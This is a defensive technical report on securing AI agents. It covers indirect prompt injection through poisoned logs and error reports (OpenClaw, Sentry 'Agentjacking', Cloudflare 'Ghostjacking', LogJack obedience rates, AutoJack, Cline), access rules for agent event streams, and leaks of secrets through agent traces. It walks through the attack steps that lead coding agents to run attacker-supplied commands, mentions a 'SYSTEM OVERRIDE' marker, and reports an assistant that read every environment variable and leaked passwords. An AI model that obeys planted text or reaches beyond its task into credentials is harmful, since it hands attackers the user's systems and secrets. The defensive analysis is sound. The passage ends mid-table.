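Software normally records what it receives, so its logs contain text written by outsiders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating intrusions with agents, lists file names, request settings and browser descriptions among the parts an attacker can choose. An engineer who found a command in a browser description would probably be suspicious, but a language model may follow it. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone plants text where a model will later read it and take it as an instruction.

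Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an early case. When a connection closed before it was fully set up, the OpenClaw assistant logged two headers that the caller had filled in. The headers and the rest of the request had room for almost 14,800 characters in total, or roughly 2,500 words. OpenClaw might read that log if its owner later asked why something wasn't working.

Requiring a login did not stop outsiders from writing to OpenClaw's logs, because OpenClaw logged failed attempts too. Scanners had found tens of thousands of control panels, and an outsider could probably have put text in the logs of any that ran an affected version.

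In Eye Security's test, the text imitated the end of one log record and the start of another. The agent warned of a possible injection and took no action. Eye Security could not reliably make the agent obey the text. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438* (2026) gives the flaw a score of only 3.1. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, before Eye Security published its account.

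### Agentjacking and the count of 2,388 organisations

In June, Tenet Security, a company that specialises in protecting agents, showed that coding agents could be less cautious. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and applications:

1. A website's code contains a Sentry key so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The key is public by design and can only add reports, not read them.
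2. An attacker copies the key and sends a false report, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix unresolved errors, and the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent follows the advice and runs the attacker's program with the developer's permissions.

In the tests, the planted command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. A criminal's package could have taken cloud keys and the addresses of private code repositories.

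Tenet searched websites' code, Censys data and other sources, and counted 2,388 organisations with a valid public key that an attacker could use to submit false reports. An attacker could complete the second step against any of them, but the count doesn't show how many had connected a coding agent to Sentry.

Tenet saw agents act on its reports at more than 100 organisations, which is good evidence that the attack worked outside a laboratory. That is about 4% of the 2,388 organisations, but it is not a success rate, because it is unclear how many of them received a test report. Tenet's published success rate is 85%. The Hacker News (2026) describes this as a rate against injected errors, while VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* describes it as a rate across tested agents. Neither description justifies assuming that the attack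 would work at 85% of the 2,388 organisations.

In August, Tenet extended the attack to Cloudflare, whose firewall blocks malicious web requests and logs them word for word. Coker (2026) explains in *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* that an agent asked to review the blocked requests could read an attacker's text and redirect the company's web traffic and email. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. Tenet also concluded that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable, but that figure seems to be based on how many use the products (42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, a monitoring service). A company is at risk only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can act on them.

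### How often models obey a poisoned log

Results depend heavily on the model, the wording and the agent's instructions, which helps explain why OpenClaw refused and Claude Code obeyed. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models on 32 poisoned cloud records, five times each. The test program intercepted the models' commands before they ran.

| Model | Tried the planted command exactly | Tried any dangerous command | Tried the planted command when told only to report |
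|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Text that resembled ordinary company procedure worked best. In all five trials, GPT-4o followed an entry that cited a made-up procedure number but did not follow one marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE".

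Some models tried dangerous commands even on harmless records, so the third column alone doesn't show the effect of the poisoned records. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18% of trials with harmless records, so the poisoned records did not make it more dangerous overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so on harmless records, which suggests the planted text influenced it even though it never copied the command.

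Developers have released newer models since April, so these rates may be out of date. No successes in 160 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. Even a very low rate would leave some risk, because an attacker can easily send thousands of log entries.

### AutoJack and the local command channel

AutoGen Studio is Microsoft's open-source tool for trying out teams of agents. A development version let programs on the developer's computer ask it, over a WebSocket connection, to start an MCP server. Microsoft found three faults in this command channel and named the resulting attack AutoJack. The channel accepted connections if they came from a local page, a check that a browsing agent on the same computer could get around. The application's login check skipped the channel, whose own code was supposed to check callers but didn't. AutoGen Studio also started whatever program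 the connection request named.

In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarise a web page. A script in the page connected to the command channel and made AutoGen Studio open the Windows calculator. An attacker could have chosen a more harmful program. Loading the page was enough to run the script, regardless of how the model processed the page's text. A filter for prompt injection might stop text that directs an agent to such a page, but it would not stop the script.

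Microsoft states that the affected part was "never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release"; PyPI is the usual source of Python software. Only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its main GitHub branch after the channel was added and before it was fixed were exposed. Microsoft checked its statement by inspecting the current published package, version 0.4.2.2, and found none of the channel's code, but that inspection does not cover other releases.

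Cline, a widely used coding agent, had a similar flaw in software that people had installed. Layani (2026), in *Cross the Cline*, explains that any website a developer visited could connect to the local server behind Cline's task board, although developers assumed that only they could communicate with the agent, through Cline's own interface. According to OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026), the site could read the agent's chat messages live and hijack its terminal, which explains the severity score of 9.6. In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026) described the same missing check in another Cline dashboard.

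### Who wrote, who read and what happened next

| Case | Who could write | Who or what received the text | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI | Anyone who could reach the server | People and programs watching the stream | A person believed the event, or a program acted on it |
| OpenClaw | Anyone who could reach the panel, even without a login | The owner's agent | The owner asked for help, and the agent read the log and obeyed |
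| Agentjacking | Anyone with the website's public key | A developer's coding agent | The developer asked for a fix, and the agent ran the planted command |
| AutoJack | The author of a page the agent opened | AutoGen Studio's command channel | The agent loaded the page, and AutoGen Studio started the named program |

PraisonAI and AutoGen Studio lacked checks that their developers could add. Sentry's problem is harder to fix because its service is meant to accept reports from strangers' browsers. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and blocked one specific string, which an attacker can presumably reword. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that Sentry cannot see what a customer's agent does with a report, while the agent's maker doesn't know the customer's business well enough to recognise every bad instruction. Much of the work of preventing these attacks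 therefore falls to the company that connects the agent to Sentry.

### What each defence leaves open

Authenticating writers would stop strangers from forging PraisonAI events, but a trusted writer can still record text from an untrusted source. If a customer types a command into the grocer's delivery-notes box and the order fails, the grocer's server writes the note into the error log. The entry would pass a check on who wrote it. Cloudflare's log has the same weakness.

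An origin check would have protected Cline's users from hostile websites. When a page opens a WebSocket connection, the browser adds an `Origin` header naming the site the page came from, and the server can refuse connections from every site but its own. Other programs can put anything in that header, as Eye Security did with its planted text, so an agent that can run code can forge it.

Microsoft argues that a page in a browsing agent's browser also passes the check, because that browser runs on the same computer. This explanation seems incomplete. The header normally names the page's site, wherever the browser runs, so a page from an outside site should still fail. Microsoft's demonstration was local, and its test page may have had a local address, which could explain why it passed. Either way, the server needs a second check. For Cline, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-39238* recommends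 a secret token, created each time the server starts, that every connection must include. An agent running under the developer's account might be able to find that token, so Microsoft also advises giving browsing agents a separate account or machine.

Labelling log text as untrusted is easy but unreliable. Tenet's target agents ran the planted code even when they were instructed to distrust tool output. Sternberg attributes this to the agent treating the fix as the result of its own investigation, so the warning never seems to apply. Shah's instruction to report findings without carrying out fixes worked much better, but it also stops the agent from making legitimate repairs.

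Filters can help, though the standard ones did badly in Shah's tests. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 poisoned records and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a filter that took account of the records' structure did better, blocking attacks on operations agents without hurting their normal work. A filter may still have to leave in the free text of an error message, because engineers often need it to find the fault.

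The most dependable defence is to give the command channel its own login and not to accept instructions over connections meant for watching the agent. In Microsoft's fix, the client first submits the program's details in a request that goes through the normal login, and the WebSocket connection can then refer only to those stored details. However, the login gives no protection if AutoGen Studio is run with authentication switched off.

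The same separation is possible inside an agent. If the agent that reads the grocer's logs has no tool for changing anything, a planted command cannot run there. But the agent can still pass on a false diagnosis. Tenet exploited this with Seer, Sentry's AI, which read a fake report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then relied on Seer's conclusion and ran the code.

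Both Shah and Tenet recommend that a person approve risky commands. The grocer's duty manager would need to see that the proposed fix came from a customer's delivery note, because a plausible command attributed to "the error log" is easy to approve at 2 a.m. If strangers can also forge events, they can add a false diagnosis that makes the command look reasonable.

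## How should a service decide who may read a stream?

A separate login for the command channel stops people who are only watching from directing the agent, but the service still has to decide who may watch. No single check is enough for that, so the service should send an event to a reader only if all seven conditions in the table hold. The table shows whom each condition would keep out at the online grocer.

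| Condition | Whom it keeps out |
|---|---|
| The access token is genuine and has not expired | A stranger without an account, or a thief with yesterday's token |
| The token's audience is the agent service | A program that holds only the engineer's calendar token |
| The token's tenant is the one that owns the agent | An employee of the grocer's rival |
| The reader has a role on this agent | A cashier |
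| The reader has a right to this stream, as its owner or because the owner shared it | An auditor who reviews checkout faults but has no part in the fraud inquiry |
| The reader's role covers this kind of event | A shop manager who needs to know when payments will work again, but not the database password |
| All of this is still true now | A contractor whose role the grocer withdrew ten minutes ago |

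One failed condition is enough for a refusal. In Tsarimi's account, Azure SRE Agent's hub checked only the first two.

A contractor who signs in from another company's tenant would fail the tenant condition. The grocer could add an exception to the rule, but giving the contractor a guest account in the grocer's own tenant is safer. The rule then stays simple, and the grocer can close the account when the job ends.

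### The rule in code

A developer can check the first six conditions in one function and meet the seventh by calling that function again whenever the server is about to send something. In this pseudocode, `PROGRESS` is the least sensitive kind of event.

```
may_read(reader, stream, kind):
    return token_is_valid(reader.token)
       and reader.token.audience == THIS_SERVICE
       and reader.token.tenant == stream.tenant
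       and has_role(reader.user, stream.agent)
       and owns_or_shares(reader.user, stream)
       and role_covers(reader.user, stream.agent, kind)

on_connect(reader, stream_id):
    if not token_is_valid(reader.token):
        refuse "Please log in"
    stream = find_stream(stream_id, reader.token.tenant)
    if stream is missing or not may_read(reader, stream, PROGRESS):
        refuse "Not Found"
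    add reader to stream.readers

on_event(stream, event):
    for each reader in stream.readers:
        if not may_read(reader, stream, PROGRESS):
            disconnect reader
        else if may_read(reader, stream, event.kind):
            send event to reader

on_replay(reader, stream, last_seen):      # only after on_connect succeeds
    for each stored event in stream after last_seen:
        if may_read(reader, stream, event.kind):
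            send event to reader
```

The functions that check roles and sharing read the service's current records. A role written into the token could be out of date, because it is set when the identity service issues the token.

`find_stream` searches only the reader's own tenant, and the server gives the same answer whether a stream is missing or forbidden. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol through which one agent asks another to do work. It similarly requires servers to check authorisation before they run any database query that could reveal the existence of a record the caller isn't allowed to access.

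When a reader's program requests a replay, it supplies the number of the last event it saw, so it can send zero and request the whole history. The service therefore needs to filter replayed events the same way it filters live ones. It should also check the reader's current rights rather than those they had when the events occurred. This prevents someone who has just lost a role from getting the events back by reconnecting. It also prevents an engineer who has left the on-call team from rereading old investigations, which is inconvenient if they still have a report to write.

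The Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) avoids the problem because its 28 July revision removed replay. A client that loses its connection has to send the request again. Developers have one fewer path to protect, but the server may have to repeat a slow search, and a request that changes something could take effect twice.

A cache between the server and its readers can also replay data, because it returns stored answers without running the access rule. The same MCP revision requires servers to mark certain answers as public or private, which determines whether shared caches may store them.

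### Filtering events on the server

A web page can't reliably hide events that the server has already sent, because readers control their own browsers and can inspect everything that arrives. Sending every event to every reader is easy to build, but it exposes events that some readers shouldn't see.

Some agents already hide part of their work without an access rule. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that what the user of an OpenClaw-style agent sees depends on the communication channel, the software that serves it and a verbosity setting. The hidden messages can contain sensitive data. If readers can raise the verbosity themselves, the setting reduces clutter but does not keep that data from them.

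Running the full rule for every reader and event would take at least 10,000 decisions in an investigation with 500 events and 20 readers. Sorting the readers in advance would require fewer decisions. SignalR, the toolkit behind Azure SRE Agent's hub, lets a server place connections in named groups. The grocer's service could keep one group for progress messages and another for the full record, check each reader before adding them to a group, and send each event only to the groups allowed to receive it.

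Microsoft warns that SignalR groups "are not a security feature", because they lack the expiry and revocation that a token's claims have. The service therefore has to remove a reader from the group when their role ends. SignalR also does not keep a connection's group membership when it reconnects, which is safe as long as the service repeats the access check before adding the reader back.

SignalR can also send messages to a single user, using an identifier the developer chooses. Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization in ASP.NET Core SignalR* warns that the identifier must be unique, or one user's messages could go to another. A display name would be a poor choice for a service with many tenants, since two customers may each employ an Alex Smith.

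The next decision is what each group receives. At the grocer, the service might divide the events like this:

| Event | Shop manager | Duty manager, who approves changes | Night engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of the job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Tool call | "Running a check" | Only the command that needs approval | Yes |
| Tool output | No | Only the evidence for that command | Yes |
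| Agent's answer | "Cause found" | Yes | Yes |

The server chooses the messages the shop manager sees from a set of fixed phrases. A summary written by the model would be more informative, but it could repeat a password or an internal address that the model had just read. With fixed phrases, though, a manager who sees "Running a check" for twenty minutes will probably phone the engineer.

Developers also add new kinds of events over time. If the server shows unfamiliar kinds only to people with full access, a developer who forgets to write a rule for a new kind hides those events from other viewers rather than leaking them.

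Some protocols make this kind of filtering difficult. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for long-running work, lets a client subscribe to updates on a task. Each update contains the task's full current state, including the final result once it exists. A shop manager who subscribed to learn when the investigation had finished would also receive its findings. A server has to use another method to share only progress.

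### Separate rights to read, approve and command

Reading a stream, approving an action and giving the agent new work should be three separate rights. If the shop manager has only the right to read, someone who steals the manager's login can learn that the checkout is down but cannot authorise a change to it.

SignalR leaves this separation to the developer. A hub offers clients a set of operations, called methods, and by default callers can use all of them without logging in. Developers can require a login or a particular permission for the whole hub, for individual methods, or for both.

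Microsoft illustrates this with a chat room that, like Azure SRE Agent, accepts sign-ins from many organisations. Anyone with a Microsoft account can chat, but only members of the organisation that owns the room may ban people or view a user's history. The sample code identifies those members by checking whether their user names end in "@microsoft.com". Comparing tenant identifiers would be more reliable, because companies can change the names on accounts.

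A permission on a method also controls only who can call that method. A client can receive a broadcast without calling any method, so method permissions would not have kept strangers from receiving Azure SRE Agent's events. The hub has to check clients when they connect and again when it selects the recipients of each message.

Approvals need their own limits. In A2A, an agent can pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that the protocol does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. A2A does forbid agents to assume that the permission covers later messages on the same task. If the duty manager approves going back to the previous release, the service should record approval for that change only and treat it as used once the change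 is complete.

Separate rights require more administration, and a small company may at times have only one person available to do all three jobs. That person can hold all three rights and still open a read-only connection for a screen on the office wall.

### Connecting without exposing a token

Programs normally send an access token in a header, but browsers don't let a web page set that header when it opens a WebSocket or a server-sent stream. SignalR's browser client therefore puts the token in the web address. Stanton-Nurse warns in *Security considerations in ASP.NET Core SignalR* that many web servers log the full address of each request, and that Microsoft's web framework does so by default. Anyone who can read those logs may find a token that still works.

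Operators can turn this logging off or strip the token from each entry. But other equipment on the way, such as a company's own proxy server, may keep logs too. A connection ticket deals with all of them:

1. The engineer's browser asks for a ticket to the checkout stream in an ordinary request, with the token in a header.
2. The server runs the access rule. If the engineer passes, it creates a long random value and stores it with the engineer's identity, the stream and an expiry time 30 seconds away.
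3. The browser opens the stream with the ticket in the address.
4. The server accepts the ticket once and deletes it.

The logs then contain only a used ticket, whereas a logged token might work for another hour and open every stream that the engineer can read. Tickets require one extra request per connection. If the service runs on several machines, they need a shared store of tickets, because the browser may get a ticket from one machine and use it on another.

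None of this helps if the server accepts callers with no credentials, as PraisonAI's event server did by default. It is safer if the server won't start until the operator has set a token. A mistake in the settings then takes the whole service down, perhaps in the middle of an outage, but that failure is at least obvious, while an open server shows no sign that anything is wrong. Operators can find such mistakes by restarting the server after each change to its settings, during working hours.

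### When a role is withdrawn

Suppose a contractor connects to the checkout stream at 2.15 a.m. for one hour, and the grocer withdraws the contractor's role at 2.25. If the server checks roles only when someone connects, the contractor can watch for another 50 minutes. If it rechecks every five minutes, the contractor loses access by 2.30 at the latest.

Someone whose access is withdrawn can keep reading the stream at most until the next recheck or the end of the connection, whichever comes first. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 people connected at once.

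| Recheck | Longest access after a withdrawal | Role checks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Only at connection | Up to 60 minutes (50 in the example) | None after connection |
| Every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 4,000 |
| Every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 12,000 |
| Every minute | 1 minute | 60,000 |

Rechecking every five minutes takes about three checks a second, which an ordinary database can handle easily. These figures hold only if each recheck reads the current roles. If the service keeps a copy of the roles for ten minutes to save time, the limit rises from five minutes to fifteen.

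If the role system notifies the hub as soon as someone withdraws a role, the hub can disconnect the reader within seconds instead of waiting for the next recheck. These notices can get lost, so the service should still recheck regularly.

The 50 minutes in the example also depend on the connection closing after an hour, which SignalR does not guarantee. According to Microsoft, SignalR validates a token only when the client connects and does not check for revocation later. By default, a WebSocket connection stays open even after the token expires, so a contractor could keep watching until the connection broke. Developers can set `CloseOnAuthenticationExpiration` to close the connection when the token expires, but expiry may be more than an hour away, so this setting doesn't replace rechecking access.

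SignalR's source code now includes a way to renew a token on an open connection. The client file *AuthenticationRefreshOptions.cs* turns on automatic renewal by default, and the server file *AuthenticationRefreshContext.cs* lets the application accept or reject each renewal. Each renewal is a good time to look up the reader's role again. But a token needs renewing only about once in its lifetime, so if the service checks the role only then, an hour could still pass between checks.

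A2A clients can also register a web address where the agent sends updates. If the contractor had registered one, updates could continue after the live connection closed, so the service has to apply its rechecks to these addresses too.

### What the protocols require

Published requirements cover parts of the access rule. The table separates what each document requires from what it only advises.

| Document | Requires | Advises | Leaves to the developer |
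|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's guidance on tokens | Checking the audience, the tenant and the caller | | Who may read which stream |
| Microsoft on SignalR | No login by default | Authorising users before adding them to groups | Rechecking roles on open connections |
| MCP's security pages | Checking the audience and keeping data from unauthorised parties | Short-lived tokens, and tying stored state to a user | Who counts as authorised |
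| MCP's Tasks extension | Task IDs that are hard to guess | | Whether the caller owns the task |
| A2A's security section | Checking access on every operation, including subscriptions | Documenting the access rules | The rules themselves, and rechecks during a subscription |

A2A has the clearest rules on streams. A server must verify that a client has access to a task before letting the client subscribe to it, and a request to list tasks may return only those visible to the caller. The protocol lets each agent's developer base access on users, roles, projects, tenants or something else. For instance, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes a service that requires callers to have a named permission on the customer's tenant before they can message an agent.

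The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions, which had tied a client's requests together under one identifier. A server that needs to remember something between requests now creates a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and the client sends it back each time. MCP's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It also advises them to add the ownership checks that LibreChat's streams lacked, by storing each handle with the user's identity from the verified token and rejecting the handle if anyone else presents it.

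The Tasks extension is weaker because it does not require the server to check who is asking about a task. It states that a server may use task IDs as "bearer tokens", credentials that work for whoever holds them, and requires only that the IDs be hard to guess. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), an analysis by the AI security company Mindgard, reports that the design proposal listed four security points, one of which required servers to check authorisation on every request about a task. The published specification repeats the other three word for word and omits that one. Mindgard thinks someone dropped it by accident while consolidating the texts.

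How much this omission matters is debatable. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) already requires servers not to return data to unauthorised parties, and a careful developer could read that as covering other people's tasks. Mindgard replies that the passage is about tokens issued for the wrong service, and that a server could obey it and still give any logged-in user any task. The ban on treating handles as proof of identity might also apply, but the page with that ban describes handles as arguments to tools, and task IDs travel in a different kind of request.

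Without the missing sentence, developers could reasonably read these texts either way, and some will probably build servers without an ownership check. The extension also lets a task last indefinitely and does not link it to the login that created it. A contractor who copied a task ID might still be able to use it long after losing the role, as long as the server accepted their login.

A practical reason for some flexibility is that many servers cannot tie a task to a caller, which leaves the task ID as the only defence, according to Model Context Protocol's explanation of the design. Servers without logins are in this position. A server that has logins should check that the task belongs to the caller.

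Mindgard says in *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026) that it reported the omission to the vendor on 30 July, two days after the specification came out. Whatever the current wording, a developer can safely follow Mindgard's advice to check ownership of every task ID in a subscription and to return the same error for a task that doesn't exist as for one that belongs to someone else.

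### Roles or attributes

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each person a role, and the role determines what they may do. Under attribute-based access control, the service applies a rule to facts about the reader, the stream and the situation. For example:

```
reader.team == stream.team
and (stream.label != "confidential" or reader.user in stream.named_readers)
```

Roles are easier to understand and audit. An administrator can check one list to see who can read the checkout agent's streams. But roles work poorly when access depends on the investigation, such as when one agent handles both the checkout faults and the fraud inquiry.

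The grocer could create a separate role for each combination of investigation kind, region and access level, but six kinds of investigation, ten regions and four levels of access would require 6 × 10 × 4 = 240 roles. An attribute-based rule could handle the same cases with three facts about each person and two about each stream.

If those facts are wrong, the service can give access to the wrong people. For example, if the personnel system takes a week to record that someone has changed teams, that person keeps the old team's access for a week. Listing everyone who can read a given stream is also harder, because the service has to test the rule against each member of staff.

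The person who starts an investigation should decide whether its stream is labeled confidential, and the agent should be able only to make the label stricter. If the agent could choose the label freely, an outsider who can plant text in a log might cause it to choose the wrong one.

Most services would do well to use both roles and attributes. A person's role on the agent can set the most they may see, and attributes can then narrow that access for particular streams. A mistaken attribute could still expose a stream to the wrong engineer, but not to a cashier who has no role on the agent.

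### When an agent acts for someone else

An agent may use one person's permissions while another person watches. Suppose the grocer's agent cannot open the payment logs, so the duty manager lets it use their permissions for one search. Microsoft's agent works this way and discards the borrowed credentials afterwards. But the search results can go into the stream, where an auditor watching the investigation could read payment logs they have no right to open.

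If the service treats the results like any other event, everyone watching in effect gets the manager's permission to see them. The strictest alternative is to show each watcher only what that person could have opened directly. But the server would have to check every watcher's access with the payment system, and it would have no clear way to handle a summary that combined material from five systems.

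A workable compromise is to show results obtained with borrowed permissions only to the lender and to people the lender names. Everyone else sees only that a search took place. The agent may repeat these results in its later reasoning, so the service should also restrict the reasoning and answers that follow the search.

To decide who may read a stream, the server must know whose authority was behind each event. Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs and traces are not enough to work this out afterwards. If an agent works for two people at once, the log shows its actions in order, but several ways of dividing them between the two people may fit the log equally well.

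The paper's worked example mistakenly presents two ways of dividing six actions as different, though both put the same three actions in each group. The general argument doesn't depend on the example, because a record that contains nothing about authority is consistent with any division of the actions.

Mishra and Sharad propose that a gateway attach an identifier to each action as it happens, showing which grant of authority the action belongs to. The records must also show when one agent passes authority to another. They argue that an ordinary session or task number is not enough, because a single grant can cover several sessions, retries and helper agents. Their system is for accountability and does not control access, but a server could use the same identifiers to decide who may see each event.

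The problem grows when agents from different companies work together. Suppose the grocer's agent asks its payment company's agent why card payments are failing. The night engineer may read the answer, but not that agent's commands or reasoning. Permission to watch one agent should not automatically cover the agents it calls, and each company's server should apply its own rule.

The last agent in such a chain can still ask a person for permission. A2A lets each agent pause its task and pass the request back until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY argues that this person needs to see both the original goal and the specific action. That is much less than every agent's full stream, so a service can let someone approve actions without letting them read everything.

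AGNTCY's own tools check an administrator's policy at each tool call, so a policy change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a new token. But the project does not yet issue permissions tied to a single task.

### Access in an emergency

Strict rules can delay urgent work. At 2.40 a.m. the night engineer realises that the fault involves the orders database and wakes a database specialist, who has no role on the agent. If only an Administrator can grant a role and the Administrator is asleep, the shop stays shut while people try to reach the Administrator by phone.

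The checks themselves take a fraction of a second, so engineers who already have the right role would hardly notice them. The delay comes from waiting for a person to grant access. A service can avoid it with emergency access, often called "break-glass" access:

1. The specialist logs in as usual, selects the checkout investigation and gives a reason.
2. The service immediately grants permission to read that stream for one hour.
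3. It notifies the stream's owner and the security team, and records when the specialist connected and what they received.
4. The permission ends automatically. Extending it requires a second person's approval.

In the pseudocode, an emergency grant would replace the checks on role, sharing and kind of event. The token, audience and tenant checks would still apply, so the grocer's rival could not gain access by declaring an emergency. The grant should not let its holder approve actions or command the agent. Only staff who could plausibly need it, such as engineers on call, should be able to request it.

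The main weakness is that the owner learns of misuse only after it has begun. A thief who took over the specialist's account could read the stream until someone reacted to the notice. This risk may be acceptable for a checkout fault, where every minute of delay loses sales. For the fraud inquiry, where an hour's delay does little harm and a suspect might be on the staff, the service should require a second person's approval before it opens the stream.

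Emergency access also needs review. If the database specialist uses it every week, the ordinary roles are too narrow and the specialist should have a role that allows this access. If nobody reads the notices, emergency access becomes an unofficial way around the rule.

An outage can also take down the system that stores the roles, and then every recheck fails. The service could keep readers who passed their last check for another 15 minutes, because disconnecting everyone would stop engineers from seeing the agent's work when they most need to. During that time it could admit nobody new, apart from a few emergency accounts that do not depend on the role system. With rechecks every five minutes, a contractor whose role the grocer had just withdrawn could then watch for up to 20 minutes.

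## How should agent records be stored, and what should follow an exposure?

After a run ends, its traces stay in databases, backups and suppliers' systems, which an access rule on the live stream does not cover. A trace should get the same protection as the most sensitive thing the agent can read. If the grocer's agent can open a settings file containing the password to the orders database, its traces should be protected as strictly as that password. Most traces will contain only timings and error messages, but nobody can tell before a run which ones will contain sensitive data.

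An operator can reduce the protection a trace needs by limiting what the agent can read. If the grocer gives the fraud inquiry its own agent, engineers can use the checkout agent's traces without coming across the inquiry.

Stored traces can contain credentials that let an attacker into other systems, as happened to Cursor, which makes coding software, in autumn 2026. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models. The key gave access to a store of coding agents' traces, a small number of which contained credentials that nobody had removed. With those credentials the attacker got into online tools that Cursor used, and from there into archived source code, support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code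 extension in Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received it in about 11 hours.

The traces exposed the API credentials of less than 0.01% of Cursor's customers. That small share did little to limit the damage, because an attacker needs only one working credential. Fireworks' access was also read-only, which prevents changing the traces but not copying them.

### How secrets enter a trace

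An agent can record a secret just by doing its job, because the trace stores what the agent reads, including any passwords in the files it opens. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, and the leak included production passwords and tokens for personnel systems. Udinmwen blames agents' lack of institutional memory, which would explain why a warning in one session did not prevent the same mistake in the next.

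The assistant admitted the leak, but a language model can be wrong about its own past actions. The traces of the ten sessions would be better evidence, though anyone who checked them would probably see the passwords too.

An agent's loop copies secrets repeatedly because each prompt repeats the one before it. A password that the agent reads at step 5 of a 40-step run appears in the next 35 prompts, so a trace that stores every prompt in full holds at least 36 copies, counting the tool's original output.

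Some developers put secrets directly into the text that agents read. Radware's *The New .env* found live keys for Google's AI services, payment systems and production databases in instruction files, where developers tell a coding agent how to work on a project. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so developers who checked only those documents would have missed it.

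Saved approvals can also contain secrets. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command, including any password it contains, in a settings file. Some developers published that file with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories.

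InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) lists 1,122 secrets in local settings files and 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings and stored agent transcripts, for a total of 2,282. The Hacker News gives 1,122 as the number of files, so the two totals may differ because one counts files and the other counts secrets.

Existing security frameworks give operators limited help with data leakage. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. Data leakage was the second least covered of nine threat categories, averaging 1.34 on a three-point scale where the researchers expected at least 2. The scores are a rough guide because a language model drafted the list of threats, which experts then reviewed.

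### Giving the agent a reference instead of a secret

The safest secret is one the agent never sees. Bashmatica's *secrets in the context window* recommends giving the agent a handle, which is a name that stands for a credential. At the grocer this could work as follows:

1. The agent asks to run a search on the database it knows as `orders-read`.
2. A separate program, which the agent cannot inspect, looks up the password and logs in.
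3. The program runs the search and returns only the results.

The trace then contains the name `orders-read`, which is useless to an outsider who cannot reach that program. The program's own logs need care, because they may record the login.

A handle does not stop an attacker who controls the agent, since the attacker can request the same searches the agent can. The handle should therefore allow only what the job needs. NVIDIA also advises limiting the network addresses an agent can contact. When its testers attacked agents with such limits, they had to work through the agents themselves, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

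Search results and settings files can still contain passwords. An operator can reduce this risk by replacing the agent's general file reader with a tool that returns one named setting at a time and hides values that look like credentials. Such a tool might have kept credentials from the coding assistant in Udinmwen's report, which needed its configuration but read everything. However, the agent will sometimes miss a fault in a setting it did not request.

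Some jobs require the agent to handle a real credential. If that credential expires after an hour, it is much less useful to someone who finds it in a trace a month later.

### Recording content only when someone switches it on

Many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for measurements and traces, to collect records from their software. Under its conventions for generative AI, a program by default records facts such as the model's name, how long each call took and any error, but not the prompts, answers, tool arguments or tool results. Operators can choose to include this content in the trace. For production systems, the conventions recommend storing it elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace, so that the content can have stricter access rules than the trace.

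The OpenTelemetry conventions were still in development in late 2025, so their details may differ between versions. They apply only to software that follows them, so a separate debugging log in the same agent may save every prompt regardless of the OpenTelemetry setting.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies the opt-in principle. PegasusAI Studio lets scientists use agents to build and run large computations on shared research computers. The facility needs to know what the agents cost and whether they work, but not to read every scientist's conversations.

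| Record | When Studio keeps it | Where |
|---|---|---|
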